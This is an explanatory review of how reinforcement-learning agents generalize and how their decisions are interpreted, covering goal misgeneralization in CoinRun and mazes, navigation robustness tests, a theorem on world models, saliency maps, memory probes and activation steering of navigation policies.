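| Cheese maze | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
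| Line maze | Target is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected surplus keys before opening the last chest |

When the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level, it might have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be, or simply moving right. To find out, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time went through and kept moving right, so it had not been heading for the wall. The value head's estimate, however, peaked just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The policy and value heads had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they shared an encoder and came from the same training run.

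Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They compute the average probability of an observed path τ under policies that each seek some goal, p_agt(τ), and under policies that react in a fixed way to whatever is directly ahead, p_dev(τ). If the path earns low reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), they count it as goal misgeneralization. They tried this on a small grid with paths from hand-written rules. The probability that a path came from a goal-seeker was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route. The calculation needs a list of candidate goals and soon becomes intractable in larger worlds.

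### How much variety corrects the goal

In CoinRun, when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. The cheese maze needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over larger and larger regions near the corner, and the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

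*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why rare training levels that penalise the wrong goal may not be enough to stop an agent from learning it. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal leads to bad behaviour in only a fraction α of training levels. An agent with that goal then loses at most α on average. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible policy, say within ε of its average return, so if α ≤ ε, a policy with the wrong goal can pass as fully trained. In the paper's grid worlds, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to penalise the wrong goal in two tasks, and about 1% in a third, before agents learned the intended one.

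One remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the highest regret, meaning the largest gap between its return and the best achievable one, so that rare levels that expose a wrong goal come up much more often. When an exact solver supplied the best achievable return, the strongest version of this method worked in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 was of this kind. When the method estimated that return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task.

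With enough tests, behaviour can also support a compact description of what an agent prefers. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes seen from above, some on one target and others on two in succession. They then offered every agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. If each object has a score, the model

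P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

predicts every choice from only 24 numbers per agent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 90% of the rest. Reward had never required consistent preferences between objects, because the agents had only one target at a time.

Shape usually mattered more than colour in these preferences, but the agent in the line maze had favoured colour, so a result from one set of objects may not hold for another. Preferences from the first training stage also persisted through the second, so an agent's latest task does not fully predict what it will pursue in new conditions.

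### Unfamiliar layouts

Policies can also lose competence in new places, even when the goal is unchanged. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018) measured this in CoinRun by training agents on different numbers of levels and testing them on new levels from the same generator. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and noticeably even with 16,000.

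Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, tested whether an agent remembers where the goal is. Their first-person agent, a simplified version of the depth-predicting agent by Mirowski and colleagues, had 1,200 steps to reach the same goal as often as possible. An agent that remembers the location should need less time for later visits than for the first. The agent passed this test when it was trained and tested in a single maze. After training on 1,000 mazes, it showed no sign of using such knowledge in 100 new ones. This result does not extend to reinforcement learning in general, since the agents in *RL²* did use what they had found in earlier episodes.

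A newer comparison measures the effect of unfamiliar layouts. In *IndustryNav*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built 24 simulated warehouses with moving workers and forklifts, and trained PPO agents that receive depth images and their own position. They tested two agents on the same 24 routes in six of the warehouses. One had trained in those six warehouses, though not on those routes, and completed 16. The other had trained only in the remaining 18 warehouses and completed 10. The sample is small, and the first agent had also trained in more warehouses, but agents trained by imitation showed a similar drop, from 11 routes to 6.

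*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) reports that training in four buildings instead of one improved performance in new buildings but reduced it on new routes through the training buildings. The suggested explanation is that similar start and goal positions need different paths in different buildings, so what the network learns in one building interferes with what it learns in another.

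### Changed cameras, lighting and motion

Other tests keep the building the same but disturb what the agent sees or how it moves. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) corrupted either the agents' colour images or the effects of their actions. The movement disturbances included biased motion, drift and motor failure, according to the review of such tests in *Knocked Off Course* (2026). Some standard agents did much worse or failed completely. Training on artificially varied images recovered only part of the lost performance.

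High scores under normal conditions do not predict how well a policy copes with these changes. *SpikingNav* (2026) compares a conventional PointNav network with one whose units communicate in brief pulses. The conventional network scored slightly higher on clean images, but the pulse-based one did much better with motion blur, a cracked lens or a defocused camera.

Changing a camera's height or field of view can also reduce performance. In *ObjectReact* (2025), a learned controller followed a route recorded with a camera 1.3 metres above the floor. When the robot's own camera was lowered to 0.4 metres, this controller's SPL fell by 48 percentage points, while a controller that used the relative positions of objects was almost unaffected. In *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026), an agent that follows written directions was trained with fields of view from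 80 to 100 degrees. It kept 71% of its normal success rate at 60 degrees but only 23% at 120 degrees, although both are 20 degrees outside the training range.

Disturbing one sensor at a time also shows which inputs a policy depends on. *NavTrust* (2026), which mostly tests agents that combine navigation with language models, blacked out colour images. Success fell by 22% to 27% for three agents that had only a colour camera. For two that also used depth, it fell by 15% and 0%. Agents often failed completely when their depth readings were degraded. But these results reveal little about which features of a sensor's readings the network uses.

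### A theorem about sufficiently general agents

The CoinRun experiments show that good performance can require less knowledge than it seems to. By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

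The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, observes the full state, and chooses its actions without randomness. It must also accept composite goals, which string together sub-goals ("reach the kitchen, then reach the charger") and can offer alternatives ("do this or that"). The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to depth n it must satisfy a regret bound:

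P(success with the agent's policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success with the best possible policy).

With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best policy would.

The proof recovers the probabilities by offering the agent choices between two bets. Imagine a doorway with a raised sill, where "move forward" gets a robot through with an unknown probability p. The goal is to do one of two things:

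- turn left first, then make ten attempts at the doorway, of which at most r succeed;
- turn right first, then make ten attempts, of which more than r succeed.

The robot's first turn reveals which bet it has taken. If p is really 0.7, the chances of winning are as follows.

| r | Turn left: at most r successes | Turn right: more than r successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
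| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

An optimal agent switches from right to left at r = 7, so the questioner estimates p as 7/10 without ever watching the robot try the doorway. An agent with δ = 0.5 could take either bet at r = 6 or r = 7, which widens the estimate to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Longer sequences of attempts narrow it again. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate P̂ is at most

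|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 100, the error is at most about 0.07.

The method was also tested on an agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not satisfy any useful regret bound. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

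The result does not extend to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the outcome of their next action. Such an agent only has to pick out the action most likely to work, without estimating how likely it is. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy of this kind gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

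### Does the theorem cover a PointNav agent?

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions by extending it to agents that act partly at random and do not see the full state. The extension requires a tighter regret bound, with δ below 0.5, because an agent could satisfy a looser bound by tossing a coin to choose between the two bets, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

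This version still requires goals about the true state of the world. The theorem fails if goals refer only to what the agent observes, because a robot whose camera shows the same picture everywhere can be optimal without knowing anything about the building. This is a problem for agents whose goal is to reach a matching view, but less so for PointNav agents, whose goal is a real location. Cifuentes also warns that a time penalty might make the theorem false, since the proof allows the agent to wander indefinitely. Navigation agents are usually given such a penalty and a limited number of steps.

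A bigger obstacle is the narrow range of goals. A PointNav agent accepts only coordinates, not goals such as crossing a doorway ten times and failing on exactly three of them. "Eventually reach these coordinates" has depth n = 1, which makes the denominator in the error bound zero, so the bound gives no information. The theorem about short-sighted agents does not cover PointNav agents either, because a distant room takes many steps to reach. Training in many separate buildings also violates the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, unless one applies the theorem to each building separately.

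An agent can reach a place without an internal model of its surroundings. Given unlimited time, a random walk gets to any reachable location, and blind agents make good progress partly by following walls. Efficient routes are better evidence of a model because they depend on information about the layout. A controlled test can sometimes show where the agent kept that information. In *RL²*, for instance, knowledge of a target found in an earlier episode had to be in the hidden state, but the test does not show which of the hidden state's numbers held it or in what form.

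The theorem has the same limitation even for agents it fully covers. Its method uses only the actions that the policy returns for each history and goal, so two networks that always return the same actions yield the same world model, even if one plans with an internal map and the other has memorised which actions to take. Richens and colleagues state that they prove such a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The method can also miss what an agent has learned about its world if the agent plans too poorly to satisfy the regret bound. In that case, they note, a probe trained on the agent's activations might still find this knowledge.

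## Which parts of the image drive an action

Input attribution assigns each part of an observation a number that measures how much it influenced one output, such as the score for turning right. A saliency map shows these numbers over the camera image. Researchers often start with a saliency map to form hypotheses because, unlike a behaviour test, it does not require them to guess beforehand which feature of a scene matters.

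### Gradients, perturbation and integrated gradients

Gradient saliency measures how fast an output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy policy with three depth readings, the gradient of the right-turn score is its row of weights, (0, −1, 1), for any readings. The result differs if the output is the log-probability of a right turn, whose gradient was (−0.11, −0.22, +0.18). The left-hand reading affects this output because open space on the left makes the competing left turn more likely.

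In a deep network, the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one input, since a different image turns different units on and off. Suppose the toy policy's right-turn score stopped rising once there were 2 metres of free space:

score = min(right, 2) − centre.

With 3.0 metres free on the right and 0.2 ahead, the score is 1.8. The gradient for the right-hand reading is zero because a small change in that reading doesn't change the score. Gradient saliency therefore assigns zero importance to the open space that made the score high.

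Perturbation methods replace part of the input and measure the change in the output. Setting the right-hand reading to 0 lowers the score by 2, which shows that the reading affects the score. But a reading of 0 means that a wall is touching the robot, so the replacement adds information as well as removing it. Setting the reading to 2.5 metres instead would not have changed the score. A grey square pasted over part of an image has the same problem, because it adds a colour and edges that were not in the scene.

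Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. For an output F, the attribution to input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of zero for all three readings, the gradient for the right-hand reading is 1 along the first two thirds of the path and 0 after that, so its attribution is 3.0 × 2/3 = 2. The centre reading's attribution is −0.2 and the left's is 0. These add up to 1.8, exactly the difference between the scores at the actual input and at the baseline, and a similar sum holds for deep networks. The attributions still depend on the choice of baseline. If it is 2.5 metres in every direction, the right-hand reading's attribution is 0.

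Like behaviour tests, all three methods depend only on how outputs vary with inputs, so they cannot distinguish networks that compute the same outputs in different ways.

### Blurring the screen of an Atari agent

Most experiments with saliency maps of reinforcement-learned agents have used Atari games, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An influential early example is the work of Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They found gradient maps hard to read and suspected that gradients often point towards images that could never occur in the game. They therefore blurred a small round patch of the current frame and measured

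S = ½ ‖u(original frames) − u(frames with the patch blurred)‖²,

where u is the list of action scores before the softmax. Blurring the patch around a ball makes its position less certain without adding a new object. They repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down an 80 × 80 frame, which takes 256 blurred copies per map, and made a second map for the value estimate.

The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied had an LSTM memory. In Pong, the agent often won with a shot that its computer opponent could not return. As the agent prepared this shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that works against this predictable opponent. But the method blurs only the latest frame, so the agent's memory may already have held the ball's course from earlier frames.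 A dark patch on such a map means that the current view of an object adds little, not necessarily that the agent ignores the object.

One experiment tested saliency maps on agents whose use of a hint was known in advance. The researchers trained agents to imitate an expert player and gave some of them a hint by encoding the expert's move in a few pixels at the top of the screen. For the others, these pixels were random. The two kinds of agent looked alike when they played, but the saliency maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hint. Of 31 students who watched both play Breakout, 35.5% picked the agent without the hint as the more robust one. After they saw the saliency videos, 58.1% did.

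The maps also helped to find a fault in weak agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents showed little response to the ghosts they should have avoided, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that there was no penalty for being caught.

### Objects inside a CoinRun network

In 2020 another team applied attribution to a hidden layer, where a channel might correspond to a kind of object. The team trained a PPO agent on CoinRun for about two billion steps. The agent had no memory and chose each action from a single 64 × 64 image, in which two small squares showed its speed.

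The team studied the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. If A(x) is the list of activations in that layer for image x, and F is the rest of the network up to the value estimate, then V(x) = F(A(x)). Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The result has one number for each channel at each place in the image. A positive number is good news for the agent, since it raises the estimated chance of finishing the level.

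To reduce the 32 channels to something easier to interpret, the team collected these attributions from a few thousand images in a large table, with a row for each place in each image and a column for each channel. They separated positive from negative attributions, then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table by the product of two much smaller ones without negative entries. This yielded a few combinations of channels that account for most of the attribution, each of them nearly a single channel. The researchers looked at the image patches that activated these combinations most and could label several as coins, buzzsaws, and enemies moving left.

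The labels explained some of the agent's mistakes. Once, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature. The agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, an enemy hid a buzzsaw from view while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent drifted towards the saw because it had no memory.

A stronger test was to remove a feature. If v is the feature's direction in the space of channels, the matrix P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes the component along v from any vector of activations. The researchers multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that layer could no longer use the feature, and ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

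| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The damage was specific, so the features helped cause the agent to avoid these hazards. (The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies may come from enemies that turned around.) But the original network failed 32.2% of levels when the buzzsaws were invisible, far more than the edited network failed with visible buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the analysis missed.

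The coin feature contributed to the value estimate, but this does not show that the agent was pursuing coins. Finding out would require a test in which the coins are moved, like the one by Langosco and colleagues.

### Variety in training and readable features

The CoinRun team found readable features only in agents trained on many different game levels. This led to its diversity hypothesis that features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, and the readable features detected objects. The game has few visual textures and simple rules, and the layers before and after those detecting objects were much harder to interpret.

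To test the idea, the team chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents for each. Two researchers then looked at eight features from each agent and judged what share made sense. The figures below are averaged over agents, and those in the last column are also averaged over the judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
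| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Agents with more readable features also tended to do better in new levels. With 100 training levels, the agent's value estimate rose smoothly, as if it had memorised the time left in each level, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. The judgements of readability were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features as readable and the other accepted 8.75%. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven". If true, it would be encouraging for navigation agents, which train in many buildings, but the experiment covers only one game and a network without memory.

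### Stories tested with altered scenes

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used saliency maps. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 equated a highlighted area with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included a proposed explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

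Atrey and colleagues then tested such explanations on agents without memory. Blurring or masking produces images that the game could never display, so they instead edited the game's state, for instance by moving a wall, and had the game render a normal image from it.

In Breakout, players can knock a tunnel through a wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. Researchers found that an agent trained on the game had no general rule for aiming at tunnels, and that what it had learned was tied to a location. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which led to a popular belief that agents learn to aim at it. If they did, the highlight should move with the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight faded on one side of the screen and grew stronger on the other. It also did not reappear when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle.

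In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes worsened the agent's results to differing degrees but hardly affected the salience of the score. The map correctly marked the score as an input that affects play, but it did not show how the agent used it. When the researchers measured distances, they found no support for a third hypothesis, that enemies become more salient as they get closer, although it had looked right to people watching the videos.

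They recommended using saliency maps to find hypotheses, and stating each hypothesis in three parts that can be tested by experiment: which objects are salient, what the agent has learned to detect, and what behaviour results.

In *Visual Navigation with Spatial Attention*, Mayo, Hazan and Tal (2021) trained an agent by reinforcement learning to find household objects using a first-person camera. At each step, their network computes an attention weight p(i, j) for every cell of a coarse grid over the camera image and multiplies the cell's features by it, so a weight near zero keeps those features from the policy. In one kitchen, the agent was looking for a toaster. The weights were high on the refrigerator until the toaster came into view, then moved to the toaster. Mayo and colleagues explain that refrigerators are a good clue to where toasters are. This explanation is plausible but still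 needs testing, because a high weight does not show which of a cell's features the policy used. One test would be to place the toaster far from the refrigerator.

### Attempts to make the maps more reliable

One weakness of the Atari maps was that they combined effects on all actions. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with chess. Removing a queen changes the value of nearly every move, so older methods highlight it even when it is irrelevant to the chosen move. *Explain Your Move* instead defines saliency as the harmonic mean of two quantities, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either is low. Δp is how much the perturbation lowers the chosen action's probability, computed with a softmax over the estimated values of all actions. K is 1/(1 + D), where D measures how far the relative probabilities of the other actions shift, so K is close to 1 when they barely change.

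Forty chess players tried 15 puzzles with or without saliency maps of a chess program's move. They solved 57% without a map, 72% with the new maps, and 41% with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method. This is good evidence that the new maps help chess players, but not that they match the program's computation, since a map could help just by marking the pieces a good player would consider.

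*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested that match more directly by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change a lot, but maps made by the original blurring method changed little when the output layer was randomized. Counting only the effect on the chosen action largely solved the problem, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism.

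In a second test, Huber and colleagues covered the whole screen and uncovered the most salient pixels first. A good map should quickly restore the network's original output. The results depended heavily on the cover, and no method did well in every version of the test. For the estimated value of Ms. Pac-Man positions, maps made with black patches scored 3.08 under a black cover, against 0.53 for random maps. Under a cover of random colours, the same maps scored 0.54, worse than the 0.85 for random maps.

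Later work has produced sharper maps and more careful measurements. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a model to generate a separate map for each action and reports that these maps are more faithful than those from five earlier methods in six environments. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how saliency changes during training and adds behavioural experiments, much as the critics had recommended.

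Attribution maps are still hard to check without a known right answer. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that researchers could check the maps in the hint-pixel experiment only because they had planted the answer. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow, and matched the original emulator exactly in 64 games. Since every step of the console's operation is known, researchers can now test an attribution method on a complex mechanism. A method that fails this test would be hard to trust elsewhere, though passing it would not guarantee success on a learned network.

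### Four policies that follow written directions

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attribution study of navigation policies so far. It examines CorrectNav, AwareVLN, DualVLN and NaVILA, which follow instructions such as "go down the hall and stop by the window". Each adapts a vision-language model, a large network already trained on pictures and text, and receives a selection of stored past images at every decision. The agents in the earlier work were recurrent and trained with rewards, so these results may not apply to a PointNav agent with an LSTM.

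The study's intervention method blurs random groups of image patches and compares the planned path before and after. For a plan of h steps, the effect of one blur is

δ = (1/h) Σⱼ [ MSE(aⱼ, ãⱼ) + λ · angle(φⱼ, φ̃ⱼ) ],

where aⱼ and φⱼ are the planned position and heading after step j, the versions with a tilde come from the blurred input, MSE is the mean squared difference, and λ balances turning against moving. A patch's saliency is the average δ over all the blurs that included it. The researchers also computed integrated gradients for the probability of the planned actions.

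At 200 decision points, they marked by hand the image regions that matter for the next action, then measured what fraction of each map's most salient pixels fell inside those regions.

| Policy | Intervention, top 1% | Intervention, top 10% | Intervention, top 50% | Integrated gradients, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
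| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

A map unrelated to the annotators' marks would score about the same as the fraction of the image they marked. That fraction is probably no higher than the scores for the top 50%, so the strongest peaks fall on relevant regions more often than by chance. But between a third and a half of the most influential pixels lay where a person saw nothing relevant. Makowski and colleagues suggest that the cause is accidental correlations in the training data or too little variety in it. Some of these pixels may also be useful in ways the annotators did not consider, such as floor that shows where the robot can walk.

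Deleting words from the instructions gave a similarly mixed result. The most influential word belonged to the current part of the task in 51% of cases for CorrectNav and 34% for NaVILA. In 48% of the samples for AwareVLN, no deletion affected the plan, perhaps because the policy could infer the missing words from the rest.

### Landmarks and matched controls

Overlap with human marks cannot establish that a policy uses the object named in its instructions. In *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight instruction-following models do so, using 7,228 decisions that each involve one named landmark. They replaced the landmark's pixels with the average colour of the rest of the image, then did the same to an area of the same shape elsewhere. If a model relies on the landmark, replacing the landmark should have the larger effect.

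It did so reliably in only 6 of 23 combinations of model, output type and images edited (current, past or both). Blanking whole images changed the output in all 23, so the models were using vision. But the test can miss reliance on landmarks, because the edit may leave an object's outline visible and the control area may also contain something useful.

Saliency maps were a poor guide to whether the model's action was acceptable and to the effect of editing a landmark. Only 2 of 60 comparisons showed attribution falling on the landmark reliably more often when the action was acceptable. The median correlation between a landmark's attribution and the extra effect of editing it was 0.047. For one model, the link between attribution and acceptable actions was positive with gradients but negative with attention weights.

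Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, found another problem with existing maps, which barely change when the agent moves on to the next part of its instructions. Their method estimates which part of the instructions each stored image relates to and favours evidence from the current part. On NaVILA, they compared their maps with those of Grad-CAM, a standard gradient method. In one set of routes, hiding the areas their maps highlighted reduced the log-probability of the chosen action much more than hiding those Grad-CAM highlighted (scores of 32.0 and 17.7). In another set, the scores were almost equal (28.5 and 27.8), although the new maps overlapped far better with objects relevant to the instructions. The hiding test is better evidence of what the policy uses than this overlap, which is partly built in because the method uses the instructions to decide what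 to keep.

### Blurred memories

Makowski and colleagues also blurred the stored images, starting with the oldest, and ran the policies over whole routes. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | No blur | 50% of memory blurred | 90% of memory blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0 | 50.0 | 35.8 |
| AwareVLN | 58.2 | 49.3 | 15.7 |
| DualVLN | 48.5 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| NaVILA | 50.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |

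All four policies performed fairly well until about half the memory was blurred. Small differences mean little here, since DualVLN did slightly better at 40% blur than with none. The large losses at 90% show that the policies depend on past images.

This experiment also shows that sensitivity measured one decision at a time can be a poor guide to performance over a complete route. When the researchers kept the policies on the correct route and recorded only changes in the next plan, CorrectNav reacted strongly to blurred memories and AwareVLN much less. Over complete routes, however, CorrectNav lost the least performance and AwareVLN the most. A changed plan does little harm if the policy can correct itself afterwards, but even rare changes can make it fail if it can't.

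### Steering the same policies

The study then edited activations inside two of the policies while they ran, a method known as steering. DualVLN outputs directions as arrow symbols, but many of its units were still associated with words such as "forward" and "left", left over from the original vision-language model. Holding the "forward" units at a high value and suppressing the "turn" units increased forward moves by 3.2% and reduced left turns by 19.3%, but reduced right turns by only 0.8%. Favouring the "left" units over the "right" units increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. These figures come from only five episodes, so they are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

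A larger effect appeared in AwareVLN, which sometimes writes out its reasoning before it acts. It did this in 12% of decisions with its usual camera and 3% with a lower, fisheye camera. The researchers subtracted the average activations before direct action from the average before reasoning, then added a multiple of the difference to one layer's activations. Adding twice the difference made AwareVLN write out its reasoning in 90% of decisions, and adding four times the difference raised this to 100%. Random changes to the activations never raised the rate above 3%.

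They then tested this edit on a real robot with a fisheye camera in more than 40 trials. The unmodified policy ran first, and when an operator judged that it had failed, the edit forced it to reason. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, so the edit turned about 59% of the failures into successes. However, a person chose when to intervene, and the robot got a second chance that the unmodified policy did not. Isolating the benefit of the added reasoning would require giving the unmodified policy a second chance from the same positions.

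## What can be decoded from the agent's memory

Makowski and colleagues could look directly at what four policies had stored, because the memories they blurred were images. A recurrent agent's memory is a list of unlabelled numbers, so researchers train a second model, called a probe, to predict some fact about the world from them. If the predictions are still accurate in buildings that were not in the probe's training data, the memory contains information about that fact, though the policy may not use it.

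### Training and testing a probe

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each unit of the hidden state h (each number in the memory) by a weight and adds up the results:

ŷ = w · h + b.

For a yes-or-no fact, a logistic function turns ŷ into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−ŷ). To fit the probe, researchers run the trained agent with its weights fixed and save the hidden state at every step, along with the correct answer from the simulator. They then choose w and b to minimize the prediction errors. No gradient flows back into the agent, so fitting the probe cannot change the hidden states it reads. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) applies the same method to a robot policy built on a vision-language model, to monitor the robot while it works.

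The test data should come from different buildings than the probe's training data. Hidden states from neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so if a researcher randomly splits the steps of one episode into training and test sets, a flexible probe can score well by matching each test state to the most similar training state.

The toy policy with one remembered number, m, shows how much the choice of probe matters. At every step m halves, and it grows by 1 after a right turn. A probe that checks whether m is at least 1 detects a right turn at the latest step without error. But m also records every earlier right turn. In binary, 1.25 is 1.01, which means a right turn at the latest step, none at the step before, and another one before that. If right turns are as common as other moves, a linear probe, which can only place a single cut-off on m, reads the third digit correctly in at most five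 cases out of eight, while a probe that can store a table always reads it correctly.

Old turns hardly affect the policy. A right turn five steps before the latest one adds 1/32 to m, which changes the score for turning right by only 0.06. A strong probe can still decode that turn perfectly from the agent's memory.

### Why researchers also probe untrained networks

A recurrent network has a memory even when its weights are random. At each step it mixes the new observation into its hidden state, and a probe can often recover some of what went in. If the position sensor reports that the robot is 5 metres from its starting point, some version of that number enters the hidden state even if the network has learned nothing.

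High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence of what a network learned in training. A better test is to move an untrained network with the same architecture along the same path and apply the same kind of probe to it. Any information the probes can decode from both networks comes from the inputs and the architecture.

### Navigation by position alone

The blind agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained in 2023 are a good subject for probing because they receive so little information. Each agent's network receives the goal's coordinates, the agent's position and heading relative to its starting point, a signal that it is close to the goal, and its previous action. The agent has no camera or touch sensor. Its memory, a three-layer LSTM, holds 3,072 numbers. The researchers trained it for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings, rewarding progress and success and using no auxiliary losses,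 then tested it on 1,008 routes in 18 unfamiliar buildings.

| Agent | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, learned | 95.1% | 0.629 |
| Wall-following program, told which way round is shorter | 100% | 0.460 |
| Learned, with depth camera and more training buildings | 94.0% | 0.830 |

The program in the middle row heads for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall. Even with an oracle telling it whether left or right is better, it takes much longer routes than the blind agent. The blind agent also follows walls and spends most of an episode near one, although its reward favours speed.

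Blind agents seem to follow walls because they do not know the building. Those that memorised the routes of a single building did not learn to do so, and reached an SPL of 0.99 there.

To follow a wall, a blind agent has to notice when it hits one. Its only clue is that a forward move changed its position by less than usual. A linear probe on the agent's hidden state could tell collisions from other steps with 98% accuracy in unfamiliar buildings. The researchers then refitted the probe with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and kept the ten units with the largest weights. With only those ten of the 3,072 units, accuracy was still 96%. When plotted, their activations formed four clusters: collisions, unobstructed forward moves, left turns and right turns.

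The baseline for these figures was random guessing (50%), not an untrained network, so some of the accuracy may come from inputs that any LSTM, even untrained, would carry forward. It is less likely that random weights would also concentrate the information in ten units.

The researchers also measured how far back the agent's useful memory goes. At each step they rebuilt the hidden state from only the last k observations, starting from zeros. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000, enough steps for the agent to travel 89 metres on average. The exact horizon is uncertain because cutting the memory puts the agent in situations it did not meet in training. Agents trained from the start with a limited memory did better, but even with 256 steps, the most the researchers had the resources to train, they did not match the original agent.

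Training split the agent's experience into segments of 256 steps, and gradients did not pass between them, so the network's way of storing information must work over much longer periods than the segments it was trained on.

### Moving a memory into another agent

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether the stored information helps with navigation. After a blind agent reached its goal, they copied its final hidden state into a second blind agent, which started from the same place with the same goal. The second agent had the same design and was trained the same way, except that it learned to begin each episode with an inherited memory. It reached an SPL of 0.850, compared with 0.629 for the first agent and about 0.84 for the best agents with cameras.

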